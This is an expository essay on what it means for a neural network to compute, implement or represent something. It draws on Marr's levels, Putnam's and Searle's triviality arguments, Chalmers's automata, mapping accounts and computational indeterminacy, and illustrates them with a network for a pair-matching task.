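# Computation, implementation and representation in claims about neural networks

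## What it means to say a network computes, implements or represents something

An artificial neural network is a mathematical system made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Language models, image classifiers and most other current AI systems are neural networks. Engineers choose a network's general design and the procedure that trains it, but nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find those steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this field with behavioural study, which looks only at which outputs follow which inputs.

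Researchers say that a network *computes* a function, that it *implements* an algorithm, or that some state inside it *represents* a concept. These are different claims, though people casually treat them as the same, and ample evidence for the first may be no evidence at all for the last. Philosophers have long argued over the same verbs as applied to brains and ordinary computers, and much of their vocabulary also applies to neural networks.

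### Units, weights and activations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sorts the units of a network into three classes. Input units hold numbers that describe something outside the network, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. Output units hold the result. Hidden units are between them, often in several layers, each feeding the next. The number a unit holds at a given moment is its activation, and the number attached to a connection is its weight.

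A network computes a unit's activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adding up the products, and applying a fixed function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. With ReLU, a whole layer's activations are h = ReLU(xW + b), where x lists the incoming activations, W holds the weights, and b holds the constants added to each sum.

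*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network in which two units together detect whether two inputs are equal. Each unit only subtracts one input from the other and applies ReLU. The first unit has weight 1 from the first input and −1 from the second, and the other unit has these weights reversed. If both inputs are 3, both sums are zero, and so are both activations. If the inputs are 5 and 3, the sums are 2 and −2, and after ReLU the activations are 2 and 0. The two activations are therefore both zero exactly when the inputs are equal.

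In most networks, training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The training program puts an example on the input units, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to that answer. It calculates these shifts by backpropagation. After many rounds, the network may give right answers even on examples that were not in its training set. Because this procedure checks only the outputs and doesn't specify how the network should produce them, it doesn't provide an explanation of how the trained network works.

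### One task and several ways to do it

One task presents four objects in two pairs. The answer is True if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs, and False otherwise. For example, the answer is True for two triangles followed by two squares, and for a triangle and a square followed by a square and a pentagon. It is False for two triangles followed by a triangle and a square. Psychologists have used versions of this task since the 1980s to test abstract thought, because it requires comparing two relations. According to Geiger and colleagues, humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons have not. Interpretability researchers have since adopted the task. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) writes it as (w = x) = (y = z), and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses it again to test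 how much such interpretability experiments can prove.

A *function*, in the mathematical sense, is a pairing of inputs with outputs. The version of the task in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses three shapes, and each input is two pairs of shapes, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Both pairs match in 9 of them and both differ in 36, so the function assigns True to 45 inputs and False to the other 36. A complete list of the 81 outputs defines the function but doesn't specify how to compute them.

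An *algorithm* is a series of steps for arriving at the answers. The obvious one checks whether the first pair match, checks whether the second pair match, then checks whether those two results are the same. Another keeps a tally, which starts at zero and goes up by one for each pair that differs, and returns False only if the final tally is one. Both algorithms give the same answers on all 81 inputs, but the final tally doesn't record which pair differed, whereas the three-step algorithm keeps a separate result for each pair until the end.

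A *physical process* is a change in some material over time, such as voltages changing in a chip or cells firing in a brain. Mathematicians can prove theorems about algorithms whether or not any machine runs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* therefore separates abstract from concrete computation, and calls the puzzle of how the two connect the "problem of computational implementation". *Implementation* is the relation between a concrete system and an abstract computation that the system carries out. The nature of this relation is disputed.

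### Four claims about one network

Suppose that a researcher has trained a network on the matching task and that it gives the right answers. The researcher might go on to say any of four things about it, each stronger than the one before:

1. The network computes the matching function.
2. The network implements the three-step algorithm.
3. One internal state, say the joint activity of certain hidden units, plays the part of the algorithm's variable "the second pair match".
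4. That state represents the sameness of the second pair.

Claim 1 is the easiest to support. With three shapes, a researcher can try all 81 inputs. Most experiments, though, use lists of numbers instead of shapes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so researchers cannot test every input, and even Claim 1 covers inputs that were never tested. Still, there is good evidence that ordinary networks can do the task. In one experiment, *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) trained networks on plain same-or-different judgements and then used them as ready-made components for the two-pair task. Every model beat chance without further training, and performance was excellent after a modest amount more.

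Claim 2 concerns how a network gets from input to output. Cognitive scientists have often disagreed about claims of this type. According to the Encyclopedia's account of connectionism, the movement that models the mind with neural networks, some connectionists hold that the brain's network implements a symbol-processing program, while others hold that symbolic processing was a bad guess about how the mind works. The two groups can agree on everything a person says and does and still disagree about how the mind produces it.

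Claim 3 adds a location. Someone can have reason to believe claim 2 without being able to make claim 3. For example, a psychologist may conclude from three-year-olds' errors that they compare each pair separately, but have no idea which cells do the comparing. Claim 4 adds a meaning. The hand-built network's units subtract numbers, which could stand for shapes or facial expressions. If we switch from one reading to the other, no weight or activation changes, but the state that meant "these two shapes are the same" now means "these two faces have the same expression". So a state's role in the arithmetic does not determine its meaning by itself. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings before asking how the states in between get theirs.

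### Why the right answers do not reveal the algorithm

A lookup table shows that the first claim can be true without the second. Suppose a device stores a table of the 81 inputs with the correct answer beside each, finds the row for the input it receives, and reads off the answer. It computes the matching function perfectly without ever comparing anything.

A neural network can be a lookup table too. Such a network could have twelve input units, three for each position, with one unit in each position set to 1 to indicate the shape there and the others set to 0. It has 81 hidden units, one for each row of the table. Each hidden unit has weight 1 from the four inputs that make up its row, weight 0 from the rest, and a constant of −3. Its sum is 4 − 3 = 1 on its own row and zero or less on any other row, where ReLU makes it zero. The 45 hidden units for rows whose answer is True connect to a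 single output unit with weight 1. This network gives 1 for True and 0 for False on every input, just as a network that compares the pairs would.

The difference shows when the systems are damaged. Removing one of those 45 hidden units changes exactly one answer. In a system that follows the three steps, if a fault makes the second comparison treat a square followed by a pentagon as a match, all nine inputs that end in that pair come out wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Iwan Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that success on a task does not tell us how a system carries it out, but its broader behaviour, including odd cases and patterns of breakdown, can indicate a particular algorithm.

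Another test is to use new objects. The table has no row for a hexagon, so a system that handles hexagons correctly without having seen one before is not using the table. Geiger and colleagues report that trained networks generalise in this way. This rules out the table, the crudest alternative, but not all the others, since the tally handles hexagons as well as the three steps do.

If the three-step algorithm predicts every output, it may well be a good *model* of the network, but that does not show that the network runs it. The Encyclopedia's entry on physical computation warns against confusing computational modelling with computation, since a program can simulate a river without the river running the program. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation has behavioural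 faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside, layer by layer. An account of the 81-unit table as a pair-by-pair comparison would have behavioural faithfulness but, on the face of it, not explanatory faithfulness. That verdict could change if the units are regrouped, and it is hard to say how much regrouping to allow.

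Looking at the weights doesn't help much either. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network built for the task, with weights set by hand so that it follows the three steps, and a second network of the same shape with trained weights. Inspecting the trained weights gives no insight into whether the second network implements the algorithm. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the network while it runs and see what changes.

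### Vehicle and content

The fourth claim conflates two things that philosophers distinguish. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal state or structure that carries the meaning, and the *content* is what the vehicle is about. In the matching network, the vehicle might be a pattern of activity over four hidden units, and the content would be "these two shapes are the same". Unlike the vehicle, the content has no size or place in the network, but it can be true or false of the objects shown.

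Williams and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often blur vehicle and content when they use the word "feature". Sometimes it means something inside the network, such as a single unit or a direction in activation space (the space in which each unit's activation is one coordinate). At other times it means a property of the input, such as being a curve or having a positive tone. Barez and colleagues define a feature in the first sense, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. This is a vehicle, identified by the content it is linked to. "Feature" is best kept for the vehicle, because using it for both hides the difference between two research questions that need separate answers. For example, researchers might ask whether a language model has any states that carry information about its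 user, which is a question about content, or whether such states lie in single units or spread across thousands of them, which is a question about vehicles.

"Representation" has a loose sense too. In machine learning it can mean any pattern of activations in a middle layer, whether or not the pattern stands for anything. In that sense, the fourth claim would be true of every network. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, therefore urges computer scientists to state which one they mean. The stricter concept requires more than a correlation between a state and a property, but what else it requires is disputed.

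### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr proposed that explaining an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The *algorithmic* level covers the steps and how inputs and outputs are represented. The *implementation* level covers the material that carries out the steps. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives Marr's example of a cash register. Its computational level is the theory of addition, with laws such as commutativity. Its algorithmic level is the method of adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9, and its implementation level is the wires and transistors.

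Claim 1 belongs to the top level but covers only half of it, because a list of 81 answers doesn't explain why anyone should want them. Claim 2 is algorithmic. Claim 3 links a variable at the algorithmic level to part of the underlying machinery. Claim 4 is harder to place because its vehicle is part of the machinery, but its content concerns the shapes in front of the system, which only an account of what the task is about would include.

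Marr's vocabulary can mislead here, because "implementation" can mean either the lowest level of his scheme or the relation between levels. Neural networks add a further complication, because their weights and activations are themselves mathematical and can run on many kinds of chip. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, fits them better. It has four levels, and separates the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms from the realisation of those mechanisms in hardware. For a network, the layers and weights are the mechanisms and the chip is the hardware. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put both on the implementation level and observe that, formally, we know essentially everything about that level. We still lack an account of the level above it.

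### Three questions about physical computation

Theories of what it takes for a physical system to compute are numerous and seem to contradict one another. Danielle Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that many of them do not, because they answer different questions. The trouble started, on this diagnosis, with an ambiguity. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers asked under what conditions a physical system implements "a given computation". That phrase may mean an abstract structure, such as a Turing machine (an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules). It may also mean a specific process, such as adding as opposed to multiplying. Chalmers meant the structure, but later writers often took up the question in the other sense. Williams states three questions in place of the one:

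- "What are the conditions under which a physical system implements a computational structure?" (the implementation question)
- "Which computational process(es) does the physical system perform?" (the interpretation question)
- "How are computing systems distinguished from non-computing systems?" (the individuation question)

The first asks how a formal structure relates to the causal structure of a physical thing, and Williams holds that one can answer it without mentioning meaning. The second is where meaning comes in. Suppose that everyone agrees on the structure a device has. It may still be open whether the device performs the logical operation "and" or the operation "or", and theories that appeal to what its states represent are, for Williams, answers to that. The third is the question of what a calculator has and a rock lacks. Some philosophers reply that there is no computation without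 representation and others deny it, and Williams thinks a theory of computation may leave the matter open. ("Individuation" has another use as well, for what makes a computation this one and not another. In that use it lies closer to Williams's second question.)

Claims 2 and 3 about the matching network raise the implementation question. Claim 1 raises the interpretation question in a mild form, since someone has to say which output counts as True. The individuation question causes less trouble for networks than for brains, because a network normally runs on a digital computer, the standard example of something that computes.

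Williams admits that the scheme is revisionary, since it implies that some philosophers have been answering a different question from the one they thought they were answering. A more serious concern is that the first two questions may not have independent answers. For Geiger and colleagues, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted redescriptions of that system. One proposal for fixing that class is to permit only operations on parts that carry meaning. If this proposal is right, a researcher must settle something about the fourth claim about the matching network before establishing the second. Williams's two questions would remain distinct, but a theory of implementation would have to take meaning into account.

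## Implementation as a mapping from physical states to computational states

One of the earliest answers to the implementation question is that a physical system implements a computation if its states, and the changes between them, correspond to those of the computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed this in the 1960s. In 1988 he used much the same idea to argue that a rock implements every computation of a certain kind. If he was right, saying that a network implements an algorithm is pointless, because the claim could hardly be false. Most later theories of implementation keep the mapping and add conditions to block Putnam's argument.

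### The simple mapping account

Philosophers now call the bare version of this view the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a physical system P implements a computation C just in case:

1. There is a mapping f from physical states of P to computational states of C.
2. For every transition s₁ → s₂ in C, if P is in a physical state p₁ with f(p₁) = s₁, it then goes into a physical state p₂ with f(p₂) = s₂.

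A physical system usually has far more states than a computation does, since a voltage or a temperature can take any value in a range. In practice, f therefore sends whole groups of physical states to one computational state and leaves other physical states out. Take an electronic NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. An engineer might count any voltage near 4 as a 1 and any voltage near 7 as a 0, and ignore the rest. The gate meets the second condition if an input near 4 volts is always followed by an output near 7, and the reverse. (Swapping the labels leaves a NOT gate a NOT gate, although it would turn an AND gate into an OR gate.)

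The account is attractive partly because it explains how very different machines can run the same program, since only the pattern of changes matters. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, lists some of the stranger devices that supporters of this idea have imagined, including gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and a flock of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. The account also needs no theory of meaning or purpose, and it applies in the same way to simple automata, Turing machines and programs.

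Its weakness is that both conditions are easy to satisfy. Condition 1 doesn't limit how f may group the physical states. Condition 2 is a material conditional, so it is true as long as the system never actually enters a state that maps to s₁ without going on to one that maps to s₂. This may be true by luck, or because the system never enters a state that maps to s₁ at all.

The Encyclopedia illustrates this with a rock that warms in the sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. The computation is a NOT gate whose output returns as its next input, so it alternates between 0 and 1. If T and T+2 map to 0, and T+1 and T+3 map to 1, the warming rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, the same sequence as the gate. On the simple mapping account, the rock therefore implements the gate. If T and T+3 instead map to A, T+1 to B and T+2 to C, the same warming rock implements an automaton that cycles through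 three states.

Nobody could use the rock to find out what the gate does next, because whoever wrote the mapping had to work out the gate's sequence first and then label the rock's temperatures to match.

### Putnam's construction

The Encyclopedia traces this line of thought to the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss, who asked whether the countless microscopic processes in a pail of water might, by chance, briefly run a human program. Putnam developed the idea into a purported theorem in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a finite number of states and a table of the transitions between them. The simplest kind has no inputs, so each state has exactly one successor. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every automaton of this kind.

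Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the construction and takes it apart. It runs as follows:

1. An ordinary system is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam's reason is that radiation and gravity from some natural clock are always acting on it.
2. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, these sets have no members in common.
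3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's alternates between two states, so over seven steps it must go through ABABABA.
4. Define a new physical state a, which the rock is in whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇. Define b in the same way from s₂, s₄ and s₆.
5. Map a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through abababa, as the automaton requires.
6. Being in a also causes the rock to enter b, according to Putnam, because the laws of nature fix its later states once we know its present state and everything that acts on it from then on.

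For a different automaton, only the grouping in step 4 has to change. The argument uses no fact about the rock except that it passes through enough distinct states.

Putnam did not extend this result to automata with inputs and outputs, because physical inputs and outputs cannot stand for just anything. He argued instead that a system implements every such automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares. Chalmers shows how odd this is with two machines. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other laboriously works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first machine also implements the second.

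This weaker result is more worrying for claims about neural networks. By Putnam's argument, the 81-unit lookup table implements both the three-step matching algorithm and the tally, simply because it gives the right answers. A claim about a network's algorithm would then add nothing to a claim about the function it computes. Putnam similarly concluded that functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the right internal organisation, would reduce to behaviourism, on which only outward behaviour matters.

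### Searle's wall

John Searle argued less formally for a similar conclusion. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a popular word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle did not construct the mapping or think that his case depended on it. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation that includes causal relations among program states could probably exclude walls.

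His deeper objection is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". A voltage is a 0 or a 1 only because somebody treats it that way, whereas a heart pumps blood regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, nobody could discover that the brain is a computer, even though a better definition might reduce the number of things that count as computers.

### Conditions on what would have happened

The usual first repair, the counterfactual account, strengthens condition 2. It requires that if the system were in a state that maps to s₁, it would go into a state that maps to s₂, not just that it did go from one to the other. The rock in the sun fails this test, because a rock at temperature T in the evening gets cooler.

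The repair blocks the inference from step 5 to Putnam's conclusion. Chalmers finds two gaps in that inference. First, the rock's transitions are not reliable. Had a lorry driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a total state that belongs to neither a nor b. Step 6 doesn't help, because it takes as given everything that acts on the rock during the following minute, which the rock's present state does not determine. Second, an automaton's table can include states that a given run never reaches. Suppose Putnam's automaton also had transitions from C to D and from D to E. The construction gives no physical states for C, D and E, and whatever states we picked for them, we would have no reason to expect the rock to move between them correctly. Chalmers says that Putnam has matched the rock only to a *trace*, the sequence of states in one run, which is much less than the whole automaton.

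Causal and dispositional accounts require more than a reliable pattern. On a causal account, the state that maps to s₁ must cause the state that maps to s₂. On a dispositional account, the system must have a disposition to make the change, as salt has a disposition to dissolve. The rock fails on both accounts because the sun makes it reach T+1, not its being at T. These requirements can exclude cases that satisfy a purely counterfactual condition. For example, the shadow on a sundial moves very reliably from ten to eleven, but its being at ten doesn't cause it to reach eleven.

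The philosopher Jack Copeland objected to step 4 instead. In his view, someone genuinely describing a system as computing fixes the labels first and then uses the computation to work out what the system will do. Putnam's procedure takes the automaton's sequence as given and defines the rock's states to match it, so whoever writes the mapping must already have worked out the computation.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by defending the smaller claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers can accept this. The dispute is about whether transitions that never happen should matter. There is some reason to think they shouldn't matter for consciousness. Chalmers mentions the philosopher Tim Maudlin's question of whether blocking a connection that is idle at the time could really take away somebody's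 experience. This doubt is weaker when the aim is to explain how a system does a task. A researcher who says that a network compares two pairs of shapes means the claim to hold for inputs the network has not yet received, and to predict what would go wrong if part of the network were missing.

### A clock, a dial and a memory

Chalmers then shows that even requiring strong conditionals doesn't defeat the opponent's argument. Suppose a system contains a *clock*, a part that runs through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. Most physical systems probably contain both; a scratch on a rock can serve as a dial. The notation [i, j] means that the clock is in state i and the dial is at j.

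An automaton might alternate between states A and B, or between states C and D. We can map [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1] and so on to A, and [2, 1], [4, 1] and so on to B, then map the states with the dial at 2 to C and D in the same way. If the dial is at 1, the system goes through ABAB, and it would have gone through CDCD if the dial had been at 2. Every conditional about the automaton's transitions therefore holds, including those about states that never occur. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so every system with a clock and a dial implements every such automaton.

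Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to matter. Their states form a single line that ends in a loop, or at most a few such lines, and even a wind-up toy can go through states in this way. Adding inputs lets the line branch, because the next state depends on the input, but a system with a *memory* can still implement such automata too easily. Suppose that part of the system goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can then work out which state the automaton reaches after each sequence, and group together the memory states whose sequences lead to the same automaton state. So any system with a memory, a dial and the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. The machine that always gives 0 therefore does implement the prime tester, provided that it keeps a record of its inputs.

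The hidden layer of the 81-unit network is a memory of this kind, because each input turns on a different unit. The three-step algorithm can be treated as an automaton that is in one of four states after its two comparisons: both pairs match, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. These states correspond to groups of 9, 18, 18 and 36 hidden units. The tally has three possible final values, which correspond to groups of 9, 36 and 36. On every possible input, the network turns on a unit in the right group, and that unit causes the right output. The lookup table therefore meets the counterfactual and causal conditions for both algorithms, even though it contains no comparison.

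### Automata with separate parts

Chalmers's remedy is to use a different kind of automaton, the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose states are lists [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component of the list can take several values, and the transition rules specify how its next value depends on the current list and the input. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a part for each component, each in its own region. Every transition must also hold causally, for every combination of values the parts can take.

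A finite combinatorial-state automaton has no more computational power than an ordinary finite-state automaton, which can simulate it. But implementing one requires separate parts of the physical system to stand for separate components of the computational state. Putnam's step 4 doesn't meet this requirement, because it grouped total states of the rock without assigning each component to its own part of the rock.

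The new requirement also rules out the lookup table as an implementation of the three-step algorithm. As a combinatorial automaton, the algorithm needs one component for the first pair and another, in a different place, for the second. Only one of the 81 hidden units is active at a time. A set of these units can show whether the first pair matches only if it includes all 27 units for inputs where it does or all 54 for inputs where it doesn't. Otherwise, some matching input and some non-matching input would both leave the whole set at zero. The same holds for the second pair. But any set that tracks the first pair shares units with any set that tracks the second, so the network has no separate regions for the two comparisons.

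The repair depends on the rule about separate regions, which Chalmers suspects is too strict. A computer with virtual memory may keep moving a value from one physical location to another, yet it surely still implements its program. But dropping the rule altogether would let components overlap in any way. The conditions for a combinatorial automaton would then reduce to those for an ordinary one, and the lookup table would qualify again. The problem is especially serious for neural networks, because training tends to produce what Geiger and colleagues describe as shared, overlapping encodings. If the rule means that different variables must be carried by separate units, it would exclude many networks that researchers want to describe as running an algorithm.

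Chalmers also admits that the account wrongly counts some systems as implementing a computation. If every component records the system's entire previous state, each component always holds enough information for its states to be grouped however one likes. With three components, each record triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers is content that no physically possible system could keep this up for long, but he would like a further condition that excludes such systems in principle. He suggests that each transition might have to come from one uniform mechanism rather than a collection of different ones.

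That defence works well for a theory of minds but less well for short algorithms, because the matching task's three steps end before the combinatorial explosion begins. A network could have two copies of the 81 hidden units in separate places, and a second table that gives an answer for each of the 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations. One copy could stand for the first comparison and the other for the second, and every required transition would hold, even if somebody reset one copy by hand. This network would meet Chalmers's conditions for the three-step algorithm even though it consists only of tables.

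### The robust mapping account

Another approach is to restrict the grouping directly. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that the physical states behind one computational state must resemble one another, which would rule out a set like a, whose members share only the fact that they occurred in odd-numbered minutes. Chalmers had already doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini draw the line in terms of information. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarise the theory of their 2024 book, which they call the robust mapping account. It has three conditions:

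- For each value of each variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map to it.
- The system's physical transitions map to the transitions of the computation.
- Each physical state carries the same information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to, "neither more nor less".

The third condition, physical-computational equivalence, is new and blocks Putnam's step 4. A thermometer reading of T+2 is enough to tell that the rock has reached its *second* 0, but the fact that the gate is at 0 is not, so the rock fails. In an electronic gate, by contrast, a 1 is about 4 volts every time. Kersten (2026), reviewing the book in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that Anderson and Piccinini find that one automaton construction modelled on Chalmers's meets the conditions on states and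 transitions but also fails equivalence. The clock and dial show why, because the state [3, 1] indicates that the clock is at its third step and A does not. Anderson and Piccinini call a description that fails in this way *weak*. A *robust* description meets all three conditions, and a *strong* one also requires that some agent can use the system to compute, as people use electronic computers.

If total physical states never recur, then one can also tell from the total state of a working laptop how far its computation has got. The condition therefore seems to have to be applied to the states of some chosen part, such as the voltage on one wire, which do recur.

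Neural networks raise a harder difficulty. In the hand-built network that detects equality by subtraction, the two units have activations 2 and 0 for the inputs 5 and 3, and 1 and 0 for the inputs 4 and 3. Both states map to "different", but the activations also carry information about how far apart the inputs were, which the label "different" omits. On a strict reading the network therefore fails the equivalence condition, although it clearly compares two things. It would meet the condition if we counted only the information a state carries about *later* steps. But so would the 81-unit table, because the same answer can then be predicted from the active unit and from the group it belongs to. Kersten observes that the book draws mostly on computer science and engineering, and wonders how the account fits the way other sciences use computational models.

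### What the repairs leave standing

Even with counterfactual, causal or dispositional conditions, or with Chalmers's automata, mapping views still imply that every system performs *some* computation. Chalmers says so himself, since everything implements an automaton with a single state and most things implement one with two. This view is called *limited pancomputationalism*. *Unlimited pancomputationalism* is the view that everything performs every computation, or at least a great many. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini objects that mapping views imply limited pancomputationalism whatever conditions are added, since not everything seems to compute in the sense in which a laptop does.

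Chalmers replies that the weaker result is harmless. Explaining the brain computationally requires saying *which* computation it performs, not just that it computes, and only a small fraction of physical systems implement any given complex automaton. One computer can run several programs at once, and an observer may choose which to describe, but whether the description is true does not depend on the observer. Chalmers answers Searle in the same way, arguing that Searle's wall almost certainly lacks the causal organisation that WordStar requires.

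Critics are not fully satisfied. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a galaxy, which scientists can simulate with larger or smaller cells and longer or shorter time steps. If fitting a computational description is enough for something to compute, the galaxy performs all of these computations at once, which doesn't seem to be what anyone means by saying that a computer computes. A defender can accept this result or try to show that one level of description is privileged. Anderson and Piccinini deny even the weaker result. They point out that a computational description of an ordinary circuit leaves out much of the circuit's causal structure, so nobody should expect such a description to mirror the full causal structure of a rock.

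Whether rocks perform trivial computations matters little for neural networks. Chalmers's reply is correct but limited, because it relies on the automaton's complexity, and the algorithms that researchers attribute to networks are often small. The matching algorithm, for example, has only two variables between its inputs and its answer. Requiring causal structure is also not enough by itself. Geiger and colleagues discuss a newer theorem showing that, under some mild assumptions, any large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if the mapping is unrestricted.

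## What fixes which function a device computes

Danielle Williams's interpretation question, about which function a device computes, can remain unanswered even when everyone agrees about the causes and effects inside the device. Philosophers call the underlying problem *computational indeterminacy*, in which a system's physical behaviour fits several computed functions equally well. This problem is narrower than Putnam's and arises even for an ordinary logic gate, without his artificial groupings of a rock's states.

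### One gate and two truth tables

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output. Each input and output is always at either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. The first three columns below show the gate's physical behaviour, and the last two show it in digits.

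| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high = 1 and low = 0 | If high = 0 and low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the gate makes one reading more correct than the other, and an engineer could use it for either operation.

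AND and OR are *duals*, which means that swapping every 0 and 1 in the truth table of one gives the truth table of the other. Only a few functions are their own duals, including NOT and the three-input majority function, which gives whichever digit occurs at least twice. Relabelling the voltages doesn't change which of these functions a device computes. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, report that it does change the function for 12 of the 16 possible two-input gates.

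The problem gets worse as devices have more inputs. In a self-dual function, the output for any row of the table fixes the output for the row with every input digit flipped, so only half of the 2ⁿ rows are free. A random function of n inputs therefore has a 1 in 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) chance of being self-dual, which is 1 in 4 for two inputs and 1 in 65,536 for five.

The same problem arises with arithmetic. Suppose a device's output voltage is always the sum of its two input voltages. The device adds if x volts stand for the number x, but it multiplies if x volts stand for 2ˣ. In the second case, inputs of 1 and 2 volts stand for 2 and 4, and the output of 3 volts stands for 8. As Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, slide rules work this way. The user adds two lengths, but the marks are spaced logarithmically, so the answer is a product.

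The last step of the matching algorithm can be relabelled too. Suppose part of a network receives two signals, one for each pair of shapes, and its output is high when the signals are alike. If high stands for 1, this part outputs 1 when its inputs are the same. If high stands for 0, it outputs 1 when they differ, so it computes exclusive or (XOR).

### When the digits themselves are open

The gate above has only two ranges of voltage, so we can at least see what the two digits are. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a harder case with three ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe this device with two digits, we have to group medium with either low or high. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover all the cases.

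| Inputs | Output | If only high is 1 | If medium and high are both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The device computes AND when its voltages are grouped into digits one way and OR when they are grouped the other way. In both groupings, each digit covers an unbroken range of voltages, a higher voltage never means a smaller digit, and each input reliably causes the right output. Requiring counterfactual or causal support therefore does not help us choose between them, although it was enough to rule out the claim that Putnam's rock alternates between A and B.

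Papayannopoulos and colleagues give the two problems different names. *Functional indeterminacy* is uncertainty about which physical states to count as the same digit. *Interpretative indeterminacy* is uncertainty about what the digits stand for once we have grouped the states. AND and OR are duals, so either problem can turn one into the other, which can obscure the distinction. Another of Shagrir's devices separates the two problems. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes XOR if only high counts as 1, and OR if medium and high both count as 1. Swapping labels can't turn XOR into OR, so the difference must come from the grouping.

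Shagrir combines the two devices to show that the ambiguity can affect a whole calculation. A standard circuit for adding two binary digits sends both to an AND gate, which gives the left-hand digit of the sum, and to an XOR gate, which gives the right-hand digit. If we build this circuit from the three-range devices, two high inputs produce one high output and one medium output. If only high counts as 1, the outputs are 10, binary for two, so the circuit has added 1 and 1 correctly. If medium also counts as 1, the same voltages give 11, and the circuit is a pair of OR gates.

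### The same ambiguity in a small network

D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, study how neural networks can encode statements of logic. One of their networks encodes the rules "C if A" and "C if B". A hidden unit adds the activations of units A and B, each with weight 1, to a constant of −1. Its activation is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. If A is 1 and B is 0, the total is 0, so the hidden unit turns on and then turns on unit C. If both are 0, the total is −1 and the hidden unit stays off.

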